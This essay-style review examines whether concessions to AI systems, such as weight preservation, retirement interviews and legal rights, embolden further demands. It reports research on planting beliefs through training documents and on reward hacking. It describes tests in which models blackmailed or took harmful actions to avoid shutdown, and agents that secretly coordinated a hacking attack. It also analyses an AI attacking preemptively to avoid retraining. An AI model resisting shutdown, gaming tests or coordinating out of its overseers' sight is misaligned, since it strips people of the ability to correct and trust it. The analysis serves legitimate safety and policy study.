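*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared this method with stating a false claim in the prompt. One of the 24 claims tested was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Both methods changed the model's answers to loosely related questions, such as how much a bakery should budget for maintaining its equipment. But when another model argued against the claim, models given it only in the prompt often dropped it, while models trained on the documents mostly kept to it. Training worked less well for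 claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) found that when an ordinary small model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. They then trained the model to accept any claim placed in a special tag, using documents about thousands of other false claims. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that used the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. Even so, the trained model backed down under pressure more often than a model trained on documents about the specific claim being tested.

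If the same is true of claims about concessions, telling a model in its prompt that an organisation grants reasonable requests would create a weaker expectation than training it on documents containing the same claim. Watching the organisation grant a request might have a stronger effect than either, because the model would then have evidence in its context and not just an assertion. Neither of these studies tested that possibility.

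"Belief" has a limited meaning in this research. Sutradhar and Roger say a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. They and Slocum's team also examined the models' internal activity, which in several cases resembled the activity that true statements produce. This resemblance makes it less likely that the models were only pretending to believe the facts, but the measurements are indirect.

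### Documents that change how a model behaves

A model could expect a concession without asking for one, so it matters whether training documents can change a model's behavior as well as its beliefs. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another described it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

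In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. Realistic post-training then weakened these effects substantially and brought the most blatant behaviour, overwriting the test, back to about zero.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a larger and more durable effect. They trained several fairly small models from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and gave one model about 1% more text, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between a safe action and a tempting but misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The extra text cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

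Many of the added documents described situations like those in the questions, so part of this drop could have come from training on similar cases. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions the researchers had written no documents for. The difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

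Training on documents about AI systems behaving badly raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but that model did better than the ordinary one after both received the same post-training. So a model trained on stories about AI systems winning concessions through threats won't necessarily make threats. Post-training might even work better against behaviour the model has already encountered.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports another large effect in a more capable model. Anthropic trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI characters acting well. In a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller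 model, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards.

This reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when later training pushes the other way. Their models assigned crews to trading runs in an invented world. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice of crew was also the most profitable. In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

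Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter. The model followed the charter 13% of the time after this change, but it still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

These studies are more consistent than they look from their headline numbers. Documents had lasting effects when later training supported the behaviour or was mostly about something else, but a few contrary examples were enough to override those effects. Baines and colleagues found one exception. When they used reinforcement learning on tasks where charter and profit agreed, the documents made much less difference than they had after training on examples, even though nothing in the rewards favoured profit. They also cite work from OpenAI in March 2026, which found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when developers trained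 models to reason. Most of their own results come from one training run per condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

None of these experiments used documents about concessions. They show that training text can shape a model's beliefs and conduct, but an expectation about concessions is a belief about how someone else will respond. Reward training could also produce demanding behaviour without any such belief. If a model scored higher in practice negotiations whenever it asked for more after the other side conceded something, it might learn to do this habitually, even with people who had made their final offer.

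### Repeating, predicting and acting

A model that has processed a lot of political history can repeat the claim people make that concessions reveal weakness and encourage further demands. But it may fail to predict that the person it is dealing with will concede again, and even if it does predict this, it may not ask for more.

After reinforcement learning, a version of Baines and colleagues' dispatcher that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Anyone who predicted its choices by interviewing it about the charter would have been badly wrong. Asking a model whether concessions work could be just as misleading.

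AI systems also don't always act on what they predict. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of a model bargain over ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. Sometimes the researchers gave one copy a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a long warranty should be able to offer one in return for a higher price.

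The models interpreted the lists correctly and often mentioned the other side's priorities early in their reasoning. But when only the seller had this information, the seller did worse than when neither side had it, and the buyer did better. The informed seller tended to concede on the buyer's priorities without getting enough in return. Requiring the models to write down what they would give and ask for made individual offers look more strategic but didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

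*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar gap in bargaining between buyers and suppliers. The agents recognised the structure of the problem but followed rules of thumb instead of the strategy the theory prescribes. Researchers can sometimes narrow the gap with a prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which a model has to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own.

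The p × b rule assumes that people find protest more attractive when they are more likely to win. Cosentino and colleagues' result suggests that this assumption can fail for a language model. A model could predict that the other side will probably give way again and still make a modest request, perhaps because its training rewarded agreeable answers.

### Do models ask for more when the other side gives way?

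Many of the relevant experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect in each round. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

The best response to cooperation depends on why the other player is cooperating. Against an opponent who always cooperates, defecting for ten rounds earns 50 points and cooperating earns 30. An opponent who plays tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. Against that opponent, cooperating every round still earns 30, but defecting every round earns only 14, with 5 from the first round and 1 from each of the other nine. A player who defects because it mistakes conditional cooperation for weakness therefore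 earns less than half of what it could have.

Language models differ widely in how they respond to an opponent's cooperation or defection. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that after its opponent defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as more cooperative and forgiving than people, while Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. In an earlier tournament that Payne describes, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, but OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile surroundings and did very badly there as a result.

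Some of this behaviour looks more like habit than calculation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), models cooperated at high rates, but the rate hardly changed with the reward for cooperating or the chance of another round. A player thinking ahead should cooperate less when another round is unlikely, because goodwill is then of little use. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* also found cooperation in about 90% of rounds, but its models weren't told when the game would end, so cooperating may have been sensible.

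Bargaining resembles protest more closely than the prisoner's dilemma does, because each side can ask for more or less, but the results vary here too. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people aimed for fair exchanges, whereas language models made generous offers that the other side was likely to accept. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured how rigidly negotiators held their positions when they could exchange only numbers. People scored about 0.60 to 0.65. GPT-4.1-mini conceded very easily, scoring 0.04, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller.

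A model can also raise its demands for no strategic reason. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a buyer, played by GPT-4o-mini, that named a price and then offered less and less. If the seller had just offered a discount, the buyer would have looked like it was exploiting the concession. To rule out inconsistency, a researcher would need to know how often the buyer lowered its offers when the seller hadn't offered a discount.

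The prompt matters as well as the model. Researchers can describe the same game as a diplomatic relationship or as dealings between casual friends, and a model may respond to both the description and the payoffs. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions. GPT-4o favoured aggressive agents more than the comparison model did.

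Payne's simulated nuclear crises show how much the situation can matter. Three models played the leaders of rival states in 21 games. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. Each model played only 12 games against the other two, so the percentages are rough, but such a large reversal suggests that neither model has a single level of toughness.

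Payne recorded each model's forecast, public signal and actual move separately, so predictions can be distinguished from actions. The models could reason about weakness, and one wrote that its opponent "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit." But no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, so the games can show how a model reacts to a partial retreat, but not how it reacts when the other side gives in.

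### The nearest experiment

None of these studies randomly gave a model a concession and then measured its next request. Das and Dube come closest. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five kinds of opponent. The model wasn't told which kind it faced, and it wrote out its reasoning before every move.

After each sentence of that reasoning, Das and Dube measured how likely the model was to say that its opponent always cooperated, and how likely it was to defect. In one game against such an opponent, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. Midway through another game, it inferred that the opponent had cooperated in every round, and its probability of defecting rose sharply within about five sentences.

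In games against this kind of opponent, the model typically settled on a belief about the other player roughly 40% of the way through its reasoning, but settled on a move only at the end. Changes in its belief predicted later changes in its choice better than the other way around. Like Carey's models of protest and repression, this test measures prediction and can't prove causation, but the pattern is what we'd expect if the model learned that its opponent was harmless and then took advantage of it.

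The model was less reliable against opponents whose cooperation was conditional. It ended nearly half of its rounds against tit-for-tat with the wrong belief about the opponent, and in 94.6% of those rounds it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, partly through its own defections, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent who always defects.

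The model didn't always need correct beliefs to choose well, either. It recognised a random opponent only about a quarter of the time, yet it usually made the best choice, because defection is the best response to random play anyway. Someone who saw only its moves might have thought it understood its opponent.

A cooperative move in this game isn't quite a concession, because the opponent who always cooperates does so from the first round, before the model has demanded anything. The model also can't ask for more than the rules allow, and defecting against such an opponent earns the most points. The experiment shows that one small model could infer that its opponent would keep cooperating and then act on that inference, but not that a concession made the model demand more.

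A direct test would have a model request several things from a scripted negotiator who, at random, grants one of them, refuses them all or doesn't reply. The researcher would record the model's next requests and separately ask it how likely they were to succeed. If its estimate was 30% after a refusal and 60% after a concession, but it asked for two more things in both cases, the concession would have raised its expectations without changing how much it asked for. Repeating the test in a new session, with and without saved notes, would show whether the effect lasted.

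The researcher would also have to decide whose demands to study. In the bargaining experiments, the model plays a buyer or seller with a goal the researchers gave it. A model that presses a car dealer for a better warranty because it was instructed to get a good deal may behave quite differently when it asks for something on its own behalf.

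## Which findings carry over to concessions made to AI systems

AI developers, mostly Anthropic, have begun to grant things to their own models on a small scale. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two models the ability to end chats with persistently abusive users. Its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) presents this mainly as exploratory work on AI welfare. The company remains highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

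In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights (the trained parameters) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a page of advice for users.

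Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Paying users can still talk to the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The model had also expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations, so Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company didn't promise to do the same for other models. Requests to a model retired in the ordinary way fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

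No other developer seems to have made a comparable promise by the end of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Bartak (2026), in *AI Welfare Before Certainty*, contrasts OpenAI's published policy on uncertainty about welfare with the practical commitments he would like to see. Other companies may keep their old models anyway, since Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that retired models are almost never completely deleted. But these companies could delete the models at any time without breaking a promise.

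As the term is used for governments, a concession responds to a demand, so not all of these steps count. The clearest cases are the responses to Sonnet 3.6's two requests. Claude Opus 4 had argued for its continued existence in tests with fictional scenarios, but preserving weights is at most a partial concession because a stored model isn't running. The blog is harder to classify because Anthropic proposed it.

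Anthropic gives safety as one reason for its promises. In tests, some models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions to avoid it. The company hopes models will be less likely to do this if it retires them in a way that concerns them less.

### Would rights calm AI systems or embolden them?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a detailed case that wider rights would reduce conflict. They imagine a capable AI whose goals differ from those of its developer. The developer wants to shut it down or retrain it, so the AI has a reason to strike first. Their game assigns these illustrative payoffs to the AI:

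| The AI's rights | What humans do | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack it, which includes shutdown and retraining | 1,000 | 0 |
| None | Leave it to pursue its own goals | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Protection from deletion | Exploit its work | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Protection from deletion | Leave it to pursue its own goals | 5,000 | 3,000 |

In this game, an AI without rights does better by attacking, no matter what humans do. If it is protected from deletion, it does better by obeying when humans exploit its work. But if humans then also let it pursue its own goals, attacking is again the better choice. The further concession therefore ends the peace that the first one brought, even though the AI has learned nothing about human weakness.

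Salib and Goldstein don't rely on such protections because the peace they bring is fragile, and because humans can't credibly promise to honour them as AI improves. The AI would attack if obedience were worth 900 to it instead of 1,500. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Trade leaves both sides better off, so a long future of trade can be worth more than a victory that ends it. Even then, each side would attack if it expected the other to.

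Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that trade protects people only while AI needs them. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cared nothing for them would leave them that much in exchange for their help only if it would lose more than 10% of its output without that help.

Salib and Goldstein agree that rights do little once people have nothing to offer. They expect that to take a long time, because even an AI that is better at everything can gain by leaving less valuable tasks to people. Mohseni answers that people could add something and still not add enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. Mohseni's answer is a good one, so trading rights are at best a temporary source of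 peace.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that humans could switch off a dangerous AI even if it had a right to continued existence, provided they saved its weights and state and reviewed the case regularly. They compare this to quarantine, and think an AI that would resist deletion might accept it. They don't propose such rights for current models. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist.

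Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, fears that even modest steps will backfire. He argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that a model trained to expect that it may deserve care will act as if it has a right to certain freedoms, and may be impossible to control. Brakel, in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), is more concerned with power, because millions of copies with nearly the same interests could own property, bring lawsuits and flood public debate. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights.

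Suleyman expects concessions to change what AI systems want. Brakel worries that property and legal standing would improve an AI's chance of getting what it wants, whether or not it learned anything from receiving them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that an AI with no legal way to acquire resources would look for less visible ways, whereas the law could monitor an AI-run corporation and confiscate its assets. Brakel's concern barely applies to preserving a model's weights or giving it a blog, because these give the model almost no resources. Suleyman's concern does apply to them, and he cites the Opus 3 blog as an example.

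### The worked example without learning

In the simple rule, a person protests if p × b exceeds c, where p is the chance of winning. In the worked example, a concession raised p from 0.155 to 0.302. Suppose training instead fixes a model's estimate of p at 0.155, whatever the model later encounters.

| What the other side has granted | Expected gain if p rises to 0.302 | Expected gain if p stays at 0.155 |
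|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| A quarter of the demands | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| Half | 15.1 | 7.8 |
| Three-quarters | 7.6 | 3.9 |

(In the first row, p is 0.155 in both columns because nobody has responded yet.)

With p fixed, every concession lowers the expected gain from pressing for more. Refusals also no longer deter. After a refusal, a person would lower p to 0.106 and expect to gain 10.6, but the model would still expect 15.5. A developer would therefore have no reason to fear that a concession would encourage this model, or to build a reputation for firmness with it.

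A model may make just as many requests when its expected gain is lower, because asking takes very little effort. If c were 1 instead of 20, the model would keep asking until the developer had granted about 94% of what it wanted.

It is also doubtful that training could fix p in this way. Models learn from human writing, which includes Machiavelli's advice to rulers, accounts of the Iranian revolution and many warnings that giving in invites further demands. A model may therefore have learned to interpret concessions as signs of weakness. Training would then have fixed the model's rule for interpreting concessions, but not p itself. A concession in the model's context would raise p to 0.302 without changing the model's parameters.

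So p stays fixed only if the model doesn't know about the concession or has no reason to infer anything from it. A developer can influence whether it has such a reason. In the worked example, people took a concession as a sign of weakness because weak governments conceded six times as often as strong ones. If both conceded with probability 0.6, people's belief that the government is weak would stay at 0.3, and p at 0.155.

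A developer comes close to this when it grants something to every model under a published rule, whether or not any model has pressed for it. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is an example. Its treatment of Opus 3 is not, because the company chose a model that many of its users and staff loved. A later model that learned of that decision might infer that popular models get special treatment.

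### What each mechanism needs

Each explanation of how people react to concessions depends on conditions that an AI system may or may not meet. Whether it meets them depends largely on the timescale.

| Mechanism | Within one task | Across sessions | Across model generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | If the model has a stable goal that the concession serves | If the same preference returns each time | If the next model shares the preference |
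| Learning | Through the context | Only through saved notes | Through training text |
| Changing demands | In long tasks, or when agents communicate | Through saved notes | If training creates new wants |
| Commitment | If the promise falls due before the task ends | If the model has a record of the promise | If later models learn whether the developer kept it |
| Spread | Among agents that exchange messages | Through shared notes | To any model trained on the same text |

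#### Satisfaction

A concession can satisfy a demand only if somebody still has the preference behind it. People who protest against a dam this week will still oppose it next week, but a model's stated preferences may depend on how an interviewer words the question. Anthropic acknowledges that context, the model's trust in the company, and its confidence that the interview is genuine can all bias the answers a model gives in a retirement interview.

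Suppose a model asks for a blog in 40% of interviews. If the developer provides one and tells the model, but it still asks in 40% of new interviews, the concession has satisfied nothing. If the share falls to 5%, the request probably reflected something more stable, although the model might only have learned that asking again seems ungrateful. Developers could easily run this check because they can interview the same model hundreds of times.

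Suleyman offers a reason to expect such instability. He argues that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, then treats Claude's expressions of uncertainty as a sign that it may have moral status. This is a fair objection to using a model's statements as evidence of consciousness. But the model's preferences could still affect its behaviour, because training can produce lasting dispositions. If training makes a model reliably resist replacement, a concession might still reduce that resistance.

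Preferences can also change between models. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) reports that older Claude models are often strongly averse to retirement, while newer ones are much less so. A promise designed to reassure Opus 4 might do little for its successors. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. If so, they would resemble people who hide their opinions under a repressive government, and their calm answers would be a poor guide to what they would do under pressure. We can't tell from the essay's data alone whether the newer models have adapted in this way or their preferences have really changed.

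Even if an AI system has a stable preference, a developer may make a concession that doesn't satisfy it. Anthropic has promised to keep model weights, but not to run the models again. *Model weight preservation* describes this promise as a good precedent that probably does little directly for the models. Alexander and Simon regard a suspension that never ends as equivalent to deletion.

#### Learning

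Within a single task, a model may learn that the other side keeps cooperating and take advantage of it, as one did in Das and Dube's games. What it learns across sessions depends a lot on what it writes down. An agent that asks for more computing time and gets it might save the note "10 extra hours granted", which would not teach it that objecting works, or "they gave in after I objected twice", which would.

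A concession to one model can affect later models only if it appears often enough in their training text. Tice and colleagues changed their models' behaviour by adding about 5 billion tokens of text. A thousand news articles of 1,000 tokens each would supply one five-thousandth of that. Press coverage of one retired model's blog may therefore have almost no effect on later models, unless the developer deliberately trains them on it. Human protesters learn about concessions from whatever news reaches them, but a developer can largely decide which concessions appear in its next model's training text.

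Learning can also lead a model to prefer one way of asking over another. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means and used unethical ones only when it had no other option. If models switch tactics as Lichbach's dissidents do, a developer that responds to polite requests and never to threats should get more polite requests and fewer threats.

#### Changing demands

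People's demands grow when they meet in the street and discover what they have in common. AI agents can also organise without their developers' permission. Suleyman describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, built a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages to coordinate a hacking attack, with the goal of getting a higher benchmark score. Nothing in his account suggests that they asked for better treatment or formed new demands.

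Suleyman mainly fears that training will create the demands. If a developer tells a model that it may have interests and then asks about them, the model may come to want things it would never otherwise have mentioned. This could make a concession backfire even with learning switched off. Suppose a developer grants 20 of the 100 that a model wants, and the documents explaining the decision lead the next model to want another 40. The amount left to win rises from 100 to 120, so the expected gain rises from 15.5 to 18.6, although p is still 0.155.

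Suleyman gives no evidence that this has happened, and the best available test suggests the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues made a model much less likely to resort to blackmail by training it partly on documents about Claude's constitution, the document Suleyman objects to. But their experiment didn't isolate the effect of the passages about moral status, so those passages could have made the improvement smaller.

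#### Commitment

Human protesters can punish a government that breaks a promise by protesting again, but *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that AI systems have no mechanism for dealing with people who fail to cooperate. A retired model can't resume its protest. Continued resistance is also unlikely to make a developer keep its promise, because it gives the developer a reason to retrain the model.

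Retraining has no close parallel in politics. A developer could retrain a model to stop valuing a promise, then break the promise without leaving anyone aggrieved. But if the original model foresees this and cares about its present goals, it has reason to distrust the promise or resist the retraining. A promise never to retrain the model would remove that reason, but no responsible developer could make one, because retraining is how developers correct dangerous behaviour.

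Later models may provide some of the missing enforcement, since they can read how a developer treated earlier ones. Suppose a developer gains 5 by breaking a promise but loses 2 in cooperation from each later model that learns of it. If the next four models all learn of it, the developer loses 8 and does better to keep its word. If it can keep the story out of the training text of two of them, it loses only 4 and gains by breaking the promise. Reputation is therefore a weak form of enforcement when the developer controls what its models read. Independent records would strengthen it only if they reached the models.

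Anthropic's promise to preserve weights could also conflict with safety. If a model were so dangerous that the theft of its weights could cause a catastrophe, the company might be right to delete them. Later models might trust the company more if it announced such exceptions in advance than if it made them up as it needed them.

Mohseni points out that AI systems have a commitment problem too, because an AI that is growing more powerful can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Suppose people get 60 under the present terms and expect to get only 40 once AI is stronger. They would halt development, even if a deal that gave them 70 would also leave the AI better off. Mohseni recommends creating binding commitments while people can still halt development. The protest studies offer little guidance here, because they mostly concern governments that remain stronger than the protesters.

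#### Spread to other groups

Other models can learn of a concession to one model through shared messages, saved notes or training text. This includes models from other developers, because different companies train on much of the same public writing. Bormann and Savun found that granting autonomy to one separatist group encouraged other groups to fight when the grant followed a war. If the same holds for AI systems, conceding to a model after it has threatened its developer would be more dangerous than making the same concession before any threat.

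A model might also act on another's behalf without expecting to gain anything. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings and found behaviour consistent with concern for other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more of this behaviour towards models in their own families. A model that behaves this way might react to how a developer treats other models in its family. But the study measured only apparent concern, and did not test whether a concession to one model changes another's demands.

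The human evidence applies most directly to people who campaign for AI models, because their reaction to a concession doesn't depend on what the models believe or want. Brakel mentions a "Save 4o" campaign against OpenAI replacing a model in early 2026, and a funeral for a retired Claude model that over a hundred people attended. If these people learn that Anthropic kept Opus 3 available, they may become more hopeful about their own campaigns, much as Shao's Chinese respondents became more willing to protest after reading about a concession in another city.

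### Copies instead of crowds

Protesters differ in their opinions and in how much protesting burdens them, so a concession usually changes the decisions of only some of them. Copies of one model have the same dispositions, so they may all change their behaviour at once. Suppose 1,000 people each value complete victory at 100, and their burdens from protesting are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Compare them with 1,000 identical copies that each have a burden of 20 and learn from concessions in the same way.

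| What the other side grants | People who act | Copies that act |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 155 | 0 |
| A quarter of the demands | About 227 | 1,000 |
| Half | 151 | 0 |

Real copies would be less uniform than this, because models produce text partly at random and each copy works in a different context. But a developer that slightly misjudged the threshold could still see a much larger change than any government would. And even if each copy had only a 0.1% chance of misbehaving, a million copies would produce about 1,000 incidents.

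Some findings about crowds apply less well to identical copies of an AI system. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, extremists take control after moderates accept the government's offer, but identical copies have no separate moderate faction to accept one. The free-rider problem may also be weaker. A protester can stay home and hope that others turn out, but a copy reasoning about whether to act might expect the other copies to make the same choice.

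Researchers also have no event data on AI systems, only a few public decisions about models, nearly all by one company. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly for its unusual character, so if Opus 3 never asked for anything else, that wouldn't show how another model would respond.

Researchers can, however, run a model from exactly the same starting point with and without a concession, which they can't do with a crowd. One of Tice and colleagues' test questions describes an AI that already has certain legal protections and discovers a loophole that would make the AI extremely hard for humans to modify or shut down. Asking the same question without mentioning the protections would show whether having them makes the model more willing to use the loophole.

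The most informative study would extend this to training text, because that is where AI systems differ most from protesters and where the two sides of the debate disagree. Researchers would take several copies of one model and train each on a different account of how a developer treated earlier models:

- It granted their requests under a rule that applied to every model.
- It granted requests only after models had resisted.
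- It refused all requests.
- It granted requests and later broke its promises.

The researchers would train another copy on documents about an unrelated subject. All the copies would then face the same new situations, in which they could accept a decision, make a request or take a harmful action such as sabotage. The researchers would record what each copy did, and separately ask it to estimate the chance that a request would succeed. They would need several training runs for each account.

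If Suleyman is right, copies that read about any concession should demand more than copies that read about refusals. If the learning effect is the main danger, demands should rise mostly among copies that read about rewarded resistance. If Anthropic is right that models behave better when they have some recourse, harmful actions should be least common among copies that read about the general rule, and broken promises should remove much of that benefit.
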